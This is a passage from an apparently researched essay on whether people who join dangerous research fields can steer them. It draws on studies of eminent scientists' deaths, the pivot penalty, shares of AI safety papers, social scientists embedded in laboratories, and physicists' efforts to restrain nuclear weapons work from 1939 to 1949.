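
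### Newcomers and the barriers that keep them out

This growth came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals. Many were experienced scientists from other areas. They were newcomers rather than entrants, since nothing in the data suggests that they came to make the research less dangerous.

Stars don't seem to use their power to keep outsiders away. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think instead that outsiders don't want to challenge a very eminent person. To test this and other possible barriers, they split the subfields into low and high groups on several measures. The table gives the change in papers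 by non-collaborators after a star's death.

| Measure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| How closely the subfield's papers resemble one another | +22% | +7% |
| How much its papers cite one another | +17% | +10% |
| How often its authors work in closed groups | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
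| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

Only the more eminent stars left much room for newcomers. The lower six rows cover only those stars, and in all six, more newcomers arrived where the subfield was less close-knit or the star's old colleagues had less control over money and journals. Many of the differences are not statistically significant, however, and the −8% is too imprecise to show a real decline. These are also correlations. For example, a subfield whose papers all resemble one another may attract few newcomers because it has few interesting questions left.

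The study is better evidence about the influence of eminent insiders than of newcomers. It shows that one person near the top of a profession can affect who else works on a topic and which ideas they use, even without a seat on a committee. It does not estimate the effect of one more newcomer, because the 8.6% is the combined response of everyone who was not a collaborator. A new graduate who wants this kind of influence would probably have to spend decades becoming eminent while keeping her original aims.

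It also suggests that timing matters. A researcher may find few allies for an idea while a dominant figure is active, and many more for the same idea five years after that person has gone. An entrant can't plan around deaths. A retirement or a move to another institution might create a similar opening, but the study did not test this. A safety programme that depends on one eminent leader may be vulnerable too, because her collaborators may struggle to keep it going without her.

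The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done on other subjects, which offsets some of the apparent gain. An entrant's new safety papers may likewise replace other useful work.

### The cost of changing subject

Moving to a new subject usually has a cost for the researcher. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their earlier work, using millions of papers and patents. For a scientific paper, they compared the journals it cites with those the same author cited before. The size of the move, or pivot, is

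pivot = 1 − similarity between the two sets of cited journals

A pivot of 0 means that the author draws on the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a pivot of 1 means no overlap. About 7% of papers with the smallest pivots were high-impact, defined as being among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. This "pivot penalty" appeared in nearly every field and grew over five decades. It also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers into new areas, so people changing subject when their work is already going badly can't easily explain all of it.

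An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version cautioned in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) that the rewards for changing subject may arrive too late for the citation counts to capture, that journals' preferences may have shifted, and that journals are an imperfect stand-in for fields. The reviewer also thought the paper paid too little attention to the benefits of changing subject.

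The pivot penalty can be reconciled with the study of early deaths, in which newcomers produced many highly cited papers. Those newcomers chose when to move, and a subfield of 76 articles is so small that people from a neighbouring one may barely have to change subject to join it. The two studies also measure different things, so a subfield can gain several excellent papers from outsiders even if the average person who changes subject does worse than before.

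High-energy physicists seem to avoid moving to topics far from what they already know when they can. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) takes the field's changing priorities as given and models which physicists would have to move if the field met those priorities with as little new learning as possible. This simple rule explains much of the overall pattern of who moved where. If it also holds in AI, researchers will move first to safety topics close to what they already know, and topics that require an unfamiliar way of working will stay short of staff for longer, however important they are.

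Even within a familiar subject, conventional work is the safer choice. According to Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, the extra citations from unusual research do not, on average, make up for the risk. They suggest that funders could change this by supporting risky projects more aggressively, or by funding people rather than projects.

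These disadvantages vary a great deal between entrants. A computer science graduate who starts on AI safety has little earlier work to leave behind. A 45-year-old physicist who switches to it should expect fewer citations, at least at first. This may make it harder for her to win grants, find posts and get colleagues to listen to her, though it does not make her work less useful.

An entrant may also hope to persuade colleagues to change topics, and Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money that takes. The NIH lets many scientists propose their own topics, but as LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) explains, it also issues calls for research on particular subjects, partly because what scientists prefer to study may not be what society needs most. These calls typically offered $2–3 million over four years, according to a summary by the American Council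 on Science and Health. Myers used applications from 2002 to 2009 and measured how closely each scientist's earlier work resembled the topic of each call. If scientists apply for a more distant topic only when the grant is larger, their choices show how much money offsets the distance. His model also accounted for competition, since other applicants affect whether applying is worthwhile.

The 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a small change of direction, took four times the usual funds, or about $1 million more per year. The published paper also found large switching costs, but added that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, whose better work could more than cover the cost.

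Myers's figure applies to American medical laboratories and should not be used to estimate the cost of redirecting AI researchers. It does suggest that arguments alone will seldom persuade many established scientists to change direction. Of the four ways an entrant can influence a field, hiring and setting rules about what an organisation will fund look more promising here than doing different research and hoping that others follow, though few junior employees control either hiring or funding rules.

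### Applying the results to AI companies

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other kinds of research without further evidence. They expect insiders to have an advantage when research needs expensive, specialised equipment, because whoever controls it can decide who succeeds a departing leader. This warning seems relevant to frontier AI companies. Training the largest AI models requires enormous computing power, so an outsider with a good idea would find it far harder than writing a paper about yeast.

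The economists also leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research, where companies choose problems partly by what is profitable. A company's managers can move a team to a new project in a week, regardless of how often its work is cited. Change could therefore be much faster than in a university if the managers agree with the entrant, and nearly impossible if they don't.

More importantly, none of these studies measures danger. Newcomers who bring newer methods to a subfield of virology might find safer ways to study a virus, or ways to make it spread more easily. Either result could be highly cited, and a database would record the same change of direction in both cases.

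### The share of AI research that concerns safety

In AI, researchers have at least counted how many papers are about safety. The most recent count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), covers 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify each paper from its title and abstract. They defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They classed research on discrimination or privacy as ethics, and put ordinary work on making narrow systems reliable in its own category.

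By this definition, safety's share of papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,300 a year.

Other definitions give different figures. *Brainrot* (2026) counted research on generative AI at several of the same conferences and put safety's share at about 9% in 2022 and 12% in 2025. Its largest safety topic was "information hazards". DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported an earlier estimate by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which put the share at about 2% for 2017 to 2022. That estimate covered AI research far beyond the leading conferences. Safety's share rises in both conference counts, but by about a third in *Brainrot* and more than tenfold in the other, which starts in a different year.

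Some people who joined AI research because they were worried about it probably contributed to this growth, by developing methods that others took up or by training students. But the share would also have risen for other reasons. Once companies sold language models to millions of people, they needed models that followed instructions and resisted misuse, and university researchers gained powerful systems to study. Researchers may also have started to describe familiar work as safety research when the term became fashionable, which would be hard to detect with a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts.

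Silva and Oduro, who are critical of the AI safety movement, argue that it became dominant through political and financial influence, and that it has drawn attention away from the harms AI already causes to Black people and others. If they are right, people worried about AI's dangers did help to change the field, but funders and policy advisers may have mattered more than researchers who took jobs inside it.

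Where the growth occurred also doesn't fit a simple explanation based on entrants. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* reports that article output from 2019 to 2024 grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. But the organisations that recruit people into AI safety out of concern about catastrophe have mostly been American and British. However, these counts use a broad definition of AI safety, and research in China and India was growing quickly in general.

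A rising share of safety papers is also weak evidence that the field as a whole is becoming safer. In the *Whose Safety?* data, the conferences published roughly 1,250 more safety papers in 2025 than in 2020, but about 12,000 more papers on everything else. Some of the safety papers will also have made models more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Companies also keep much of their most important research private. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which counts AI companies' publications, warns that even an accurate count may have little to do with how much the companies invest in safety.

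Finding out whether entrants caused any of the growth would require comparing similar research groups that did and did not gain an entrant over several years. Publication databases aren't enough for this comparison because they don't record why people joined.

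## Experiments that placed social scientists in laboratories

In a handful of projects, social scientists and philosophers joined laboratories to make scientists think harder about the consequences of their work. These projects are the closest thing to an experiment on entrants. Most of the visitors did no science themselves, so they were not full entrants, but they tried to influence research from within and recorded what happened.

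### The four questions

Erik Fisher of Arizona State University directed one such project, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), with money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). American law had called for nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, to take account of social concerns. For his doctorate, Fisher had worked with an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado to find out how to do this in practice. Earlier efforts, such as the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, had mostly commented on science from outside, whereas Fisher wanted to influence scientists' decisions while they were still making them.

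His tool is a sheet of paper divided into four parts. Anthony Stavrianakis, an anthropologist who took part in STIR, gives the definitions in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015):

- Opportunity: a situation in which someone has to make a decision.
- Considerations: whatever bears on the decision.
- Alternatives: the available courses of action.
- Outcomes: the choice of one or more alternatives in the light of the considerations.

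The social scientist sits down with a researcher, fills in the sheet for a decision in the researcher's current work, and repeats the exercise for weeks, without telling the researcher what to choose. Stavrianakis took out a blank sheet more than a hundred times in one laboratory in Basel. At first, researchers often deny that they make any decisions. Once they see a routine step as a choice, they may notice more alternatives and more considerations, such as effects on the environment.

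Fisher trained his recruits with an example from his own work. A doctoral student had remarked that an experimental material was "messy", but the head of the laboratory required it. After working through the alternatives with Fisher for a few weeks, the student replaced it with one that was better for both the experiment and the environment. According to Fisher, the change also opened a new line of inquiry for the whole laboratory.

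### What changed, and who judged it

Under the original plan, described in *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012), ten doctoral students would each work in two comparable laboratories, usually in different countries. The project eventually grew to 30 studies in 13 countries, according to Fisher's final report to the NSF on Grantome, a database of research grants. Each study was supposed to last 12 weeks. The laboratories worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms for new purposes), neuroscience and other new fields.

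The pairs let a student compare how laboratories responded under different national policies. But the student was supposed to intervene in both, so there was no control group, and nobody knows what the same researchers would have done without a visitor.

One of the clearest changes in experimental practice came in a study of whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. The researcher's tests of the "wet" cycle had found no sticking, so he switched to the "dry" cycle, which was much more informative. Paul Ellwood, the management student who worked with him, noted that the idea of switching had come up in an earlier session with Fisher's sheet. However, a competent researcher whose tests kept finding nothing might well have tried the dry cycle anyway.

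Other changes concerned safety more directly. Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher, asked people in one laboratory critical questions about their safety practices, and after a heated debate several of them went back to wearing lab coats. In another laboratory, a researcher called a discussion of how he disposed of nanomaterials "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped throwing them out with the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous, but the group couldn't settle the question.

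In Fisher's final report, 93% of the studies found that researchers came to see their work differently, 83% found more deliberation about values, and 66% found practical adjustments to procedures or research directions. The adjustments were closely related to how often the social scientists had used the sheet to structure their conversations. Converted from percentages into numbers of studies, the results are:

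| Use of the sheet | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in research practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| Not used in this way | 8 | 0 |

The social scientists chose for themselves how often to use the method, so the evidence that it works is weaker than it looks. Researchers in a friendly laboratory will make time for more sessions, and may also be more willing to change. The people who set the sheet aside may have been less interested in practical adjustments, and so less likely to look for them. The table also gives a return to wearing lab coats the same weight as a new direction of research.

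The social scientists who tried to bring about the changes also recorded them, using their own observations and what researchers told them. Fisher, who invented the method, then summarised the results for the project's funder. Many of the laboratory scientists praised the sessions, and one suggested including them in every doctoral project, but these scientists had agreed to host a social scientist. A stricter test would have assigned the method to laboratories at random and had someone else judge the results.

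The participants also disagreed about what should count as a result. Schuurbiers, who later published his two studies as *What happens in the Lab* (2011), distinguished first-order learning, in which scientists get better at pursuing their existing aims, from second-order learning, in which they question the aims and values themselves. At a workshop in 2010 he described a student who decided to put a mouse gene rather than a human gene into a mouse, because the gene's origin was "a bit ethical". Stavrianakis recounts that Fisher was unconvinced and asked whether anything had come of it later. This was reasonable to ask, since people can say thoughtful things to a visitor and then carry on as before. But it favours changes that appear at the bench within weeks, and doubts about the purpose of the research could take years to have any effect.

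There is little evidence on how long the changes lasted. Eighteen months after one of Schuurbiers's studies, the head of the laboratory said that only some had lasted, and suggested that these were the ones connected with a student's own research motivations.

### Working within the laboratory's aims

Stavrianakis came to think that the method kept its users within the laboratory's existing goals. In Basel he worked with a biologist named Giovanni, who was developing a way to manufacture an ingredient for a new type of antibiotic. Drug companies were putting little money into antibiotics, so when the two of them reached "alternatives" on the sheet, Giovanni suggested involving cosmetics companies, because the drug also worked against acne. The project had begun as a response to drug-resistant infections. Giovanni showed no discomfort about moving it towards skin care, and nothing on the sheet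 gave Stavrianakis a reason to object. About a week later, Giovanni said that a large pharmaceutical company had hired him.

Fisher had partly intended this. He wanted to disprove the idea that social scientists slow research down, and he noted in his final report that one laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. He also had doubts, and told Stavrianakis that they might be "simply doing the modern project better". Faster work is welcome when the research is harmless, but in a laboratory that makes viruses more transmissible, the harm from faster work could outweigh the benefit of better waste disposal.

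### Paul Rabinow and SynBERC

Stavrianakis had also been a doctoral student of Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wanted much more from scientists than Fisher did. Rabinow led the "Human Practices" group at the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a Berkeley-led coalition of laboratories that included scientists from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NSF gave the centre about $23.3 million and required it to study the ethical, security and social aspects of its work. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett argued that ethicists, anthropologists and biologists should work together on the problems they shared. They thought this meant going beyond observation, advice and oversight, and adjusting basic habits of work.

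The collaboration ended in a public dispute, which Jennifer Gollan reported for the New York Times in *Lab Fight Raises U.S. Security Issues* (2011). Rabinow's job was to evaluate the security and ethical implications of the centre's research and report to its leaders. He feared that a hacker or rogue scientist could order harmless-looking pieces of DNA from commercial suppliers and assemble them into a deadly virus. He said that in memoranda, published papers and conversations with the centre's director, Jay Keasling, he had proposed practical ways to improve security and prepare for a disaster, and that the centre had largely ignored his proposals.

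Keasling said that Rabinow had failed to do his job, because he had neither explained what he wanted to do nor done it. Kevin Costa, the administrative director, said that Rabinow never produced a practical handbook that scientists or industrial partners could understand. Companies in the project had also asked for advice on what to tell the public in a disaster, and Costa said they never got it. Rabinow replied that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility. The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The centre said that it used the same DNA and proteins that biologists had used since the 1970s, and Keasling called the idea of a terrorist ordering customised sequences "kind of far-fetched".

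In March 2010 the NSF criticised parts of the centre's security research as mainly observational, and said that progress would require a change of leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and the centre's strategic director, replaced Rabinow. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, complaining of the scientists' indifference to their responsibilities. Three of his doctoral students also left, including Stavrianakis, whose experience at the centre may have influenced his criticism of Fisher's more modest method.

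The NSF's criticism supports Keasling, and it is awkward for Rabinow, who had argued that observation was not enough. But Costa also said the biologists were waiting for Rabinow to lead while he waited for them to show more enthusiasm, which suggests that nobody at the centre treated the matter as urgent. Both accounts could be largely true, because Rabinow may have written proposals that were hard to use and the biologists may have had little wish to use them.

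The funder's requirement gave Rabinow a post, a budget and access to the director, but it didn't make the biologists adopt his proposals. When the NSF lost patience, it called for new leadership for the security work, and Rabinow lost that role. Fisher's visitors, who left every decision to their hosts, had a friendlier reception. That fits the idea that laboratories are more resistant to insiders who ask for more, but a single dispute between two strong personalities can't establish it.

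### A governance officer inside an AI company

Fisher developed his method in a university, and Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) noted that few people had tried it in industry. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) reports on a startup that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. The study's design is similar to Fisher's, but the person asking the questions, Simon Jarvers, worked for the company. He was its AI governance officer, responsible for getting it to follow rules on AI, and he studied his own attempt to do so.

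Jarvers started from the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems according to how risky they are. The company's products did not count as high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later ones did. He extracted 14 requirements that concerned software developers and adapted them with the company's chief technology officer. In November 2025, eight members of staff spent 90 minutes comparing the requirements with their current practice, proposing ways to meet them, and ranking the proposals by impact and effort. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, an academic with no ties to the company, then followed three of the resulting actions for eight weeks:

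| Action | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recording what the AI system does | About 32 hours | A working system that also helps to trace customers' errors, but meets only part of the legal requirement |
| Checking that users know they are dealing with AI | About 2 hours | No change to the product, because it already told them |
| Drawing diagrams of the system's structure | About 8 hours | Part of the required documentation, which developers thought had negligible value beyond compliance |

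The largest change was one the developers already wanted, because they needed better records to find faults. Even so, when the work hit a technical problem, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day for it, to protect a delivery to a customer. Staff ranked requirements high when they helped users or the staff themselves, and low when they seemed to serve auditors and regulators. The low-ranked requirements included formal risk management, which is probably the closest of the 14 to the concerns of someone who fears dangerous AI. The head of Schuurbiers's laboratory noticed a similar pattern in which changes lasted.

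Some participants said the workshop had improved their view of governance, and one now saw it as less of a "necessary evil". But they put their names on the surveys, and the colleague who read them had a professional interest in the workshop's success. Seven of the eight still agreed afterwards that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge the insider's bias, which they tried to limit with an outside co-facilitator and weekly academic supervision. They also say the change in attitudes may not last. The study shows that someone inside a willing company can get modest measures adopted quickly. It does not test whether a governance officer could delay a profitable product. Ethics staff in larger technology companies often have to rely on persuasion because they lack formal authority.

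### Observers compared with entrants

In all these projects, small changes in daily practice are much easier to find than changes in a research programme's purpose. The closest thing to an exception came from Federica Lucivero, a philosopher who worked with an American laboratory as part of STIR. She told its members that they were justifying their long-term research with two contradictory visions. The director accepted that there might be a tension and suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda. Fisher and Guston, who report this suggestion, do not mention a new agenda.

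These findings leave open whether insiders can change a programme's aims. Fisher's visitors mostly worked with junior researchers, for about 12 weeks, and did not try to impose aims of their own. Even a very persuasive person might achieve little under those conditions. A doctoral student who began to doubt the purpose of her work might also act on that doubt ten years later, when she ran a laboratory, and none of these studies would have recorded it.

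Like an entrant in a junior post, an embedded observer has to earn trust and persuade people who are free to ignore her. But her position gives her permission to ask naive or awkward questions. One director told Lucivero, half joking, that she made them think about things they were not supposed to think about. A colleague who asked such questions every week might soon become unpopular. An observer also adds little to the research itself, so she can do some good without speeding up dangerous work.

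An entrant who does the research herself can also choose safer experiments, notice technical problems that a visitor would miss, and eventually set the agenda. Shannon Conley, a political scientist in STIR, gained some of these advantages by learning to do laboratory work. At a genetics laboratory she became skilled at PCR, a technique for copying DNA, which earned her colleagues' trust and let her ask more searching questions. At her next laboratory, she shared techniques that helped at least one scientist get better results. If the research had been dangerous, that help would have been one of the harms of her presence.

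Rabinow and his students could leave SynBERC and still be anthropologists, but a virologist who falls out with the leaders of her field may have to give up virology. She therefore has more reason than the anthropologists had to keep her objections to herself.

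## Case histories of physicists and nuclear weapons

The observers in those laboratories mostly affected small decisions. Some of the physicists who developed nuclear weapons tried to influence much larger ones: whether to publish a discovery, drop a bomb or build a bigger one. Many of their letters, reports and minutes survive, so historians can often trace a physicist's warning to the official who set it aside.

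Case histories can't show how often attempts at influence succeed, because insiders who failed quietly or never spoke up leave few records. The surviving records can also mislead. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, argued that earlier accounts of the hydrogen bomb relied too much on the transcripts of a 1954 security hearing, and so divided scientists who kept changing their minds into two fixed camps. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that historians of science are biased towards putting scientists at the centre of their stories. That bias probably makes scientists look more influential than they were.

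### Szilard's campaign for secrecy, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, has a reputation for predicting nuclear weapons years in advance and reducing the risk from them. *New report* (2015), from the AI safety institute MIRI, introduced a study of whether he deserves that reputation. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) gives the most detailed account of Szilard's attempt to keep the key discoveries secret.

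In 1933 Szilard realised that if one particle could make a nucleus release two, those two could do the same to other nuclei, starting an enormously powerful chain reaction. He took up nuclear physics to look for an element that would behave this way, and he feared the consequences from the start. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists considered secrecy contrary to science. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

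In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned in New York that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

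A chain reaction was possible only if fission released enough new neutrons. The only other group then looking for them was Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

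The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the results back, and he deferred to the majority. On 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them and laboratories in four countries would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

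Joliot refused to join the pact against publishing. He believed in openness, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they needed to publish first to win money for research on nuclear power. A news agency had also wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the French result. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official 1945 account, mentions only one apparent reason, a letter that an American journal had received before everyone joined the pact. Weart could give a fuller explanation because he had the participants' papers and interviews.

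In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true number is about 2.5). This convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then began to support research. If Joliot had agreed not to publish, those programmes might have started later, but probably not by much, because the popular press had already reported on fission.

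Szilard had more success in 1940. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs neutrons, and found that it would work as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually sided with Szilard. Later that year German physicists made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough of it.

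Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution seems right, because although a correct number could have saved the Germans from a serious mistake, they would still have had to build reactors, extract plutonium and make a weapon during a war. Secrecy also had drawbacks for the Allies, since British researchers too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

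In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, unknown to Turner, pointed to the easiest route to a bomb. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same route because they had not seen its connection to a bomb. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission, without any government participation.

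Physicists accepted secrecy in 1940, after many had resisted it a year earlier, because German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months before. Breit's plan was also easier to carry out than the 1939 agreement, which collapsed when one laboratory refused. He needed only the cooperation of the American editors and leading scientists.

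Szilard's effect on the danger as a whole is harder to judge. He did more than any other physicist to slow the spread of the research, but in 1939 he also drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the American government to work on an atomic bomb, and so helped start the project that built it.

### The Franck Report and the petition of 1945

By 1945 the Manhattan Project employed many thousands of people under General Leslie Groves, and physicists no longer decided who learned what. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, then wrote a report opposing this recommendation.

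Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of many nations. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. Even if such an agreement were hopeless, they argued, America should wait to reveal the bomb until it had a larger stockpile, because revealing it would start an arms race. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the report.

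Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck left the report with an assistant. In a covering note, Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project, criticised it for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

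Other physicists had better access. Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, made up the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel. Four days after Franck's trip, they reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the progress of the work before the weapon was used (Science Panel, 1945). According to *The Manhattan Project*, the committee reduced this to advising President Truman to mention a new kind of weapon when he met the Allies in July.

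In the spring of 1945, James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, refused to pass on a memorandum from Szilard to Truman. In July, Szilard tried to reach Truman directly with a petition asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen the terms of peace and refused to surrender. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) had 69 co-signers in Chicago, and another 67 people signed at the Oak Ridge plant before the army stopped its circulation there as a security risk. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to interfere. Teller later said he was ashamed to have listened.

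Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels and then held on to it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret while Stimson and Truman were in Europe, and neither saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. According to *Unexpected Opposition*, only 15% of the Chicago scientists polled wanted the most effective military use, and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Someone then presented the results to suggest that 87% favoured military use of some kind.

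Even if both documents had arrived promptly, they would probably have changed little, because the Interim Committee had already made its recommendation and the scientists it trusted agreed with it. Wellerstein's research gives one reason to doubt this. Truman wrote in his journal in July that the target would be "a purely military one", and Wellerstein thinks he meant it and learned only afterwards that Hiroshima was a city. If so, he might have learned something important from a report that warned of the "wholesale destruction of civilian life". Wellerstein presents this as an interpretation, and other historians assume that Truman's staff kept him better informed.

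*Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) reports that few of the signers continued in weapons work after the war, either because they could not get security clearance or because they still objected to the work. Their absence would have reduced dissent among weapons scientists even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

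Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first and hoped that an Allied bomb would deter him from using it. Many of his colleagues had the same motive. They resembled people who join a research field to reduce its dangers, in that they worked on a terrible weapon to protect the world from another country's version of it.

Forty years later, Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that he had heard Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to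 discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

His departure did nothing to slow the bomb, and the ban kept his example from influencing anyone else. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit without voice. It is hard to argue that he would have achieved more by staying. He might have supported Szilard's petition, but it never circulated at Los Alamos.

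Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. From conversations before he left and long afterwards, he concluded that the most common reason was curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others accepted that the bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. A third group agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

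He was describing, partly from memory, colleagues who had made the opposite choice, so his account can't show how common each reason was. Galison and Bernstein support part of it. They write that virtually no scientist challenged developing the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, and that serious doubts about using it appeared only shortly before Hiroshima. Anthropologists who later worked inside weapons laboratories could observe such attitudes as they formed.

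In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once the German threat had gone. He may well have been, but the official record attributed his departure to family worries. If anyone else left with a similar cover story and never wrote about it, historians would have no way to count them.

### The 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb

Four years later some of the same physicists had a far better chance to stop a weapon. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A hydrogen bomb, then nicknamed the "Super", uses a fission bomb to ignite a much larger explosion by fusing light nuclei such as deuterium. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes the explosion bigger, limited only by the difficulty of delivering the bomb.

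After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called for an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Teller, Lawrence and their allies in Congress agreed. The AEC asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, which had almost always had the final word on technical questions.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The eight members present did not object to nuclear weapons as such, and the same report asked for more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but all hoped the world could avoid developing it. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted America to renounce it unconditionally. They said it might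 become a "weapon of genocide", and argued that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi proposed instead to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought America could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

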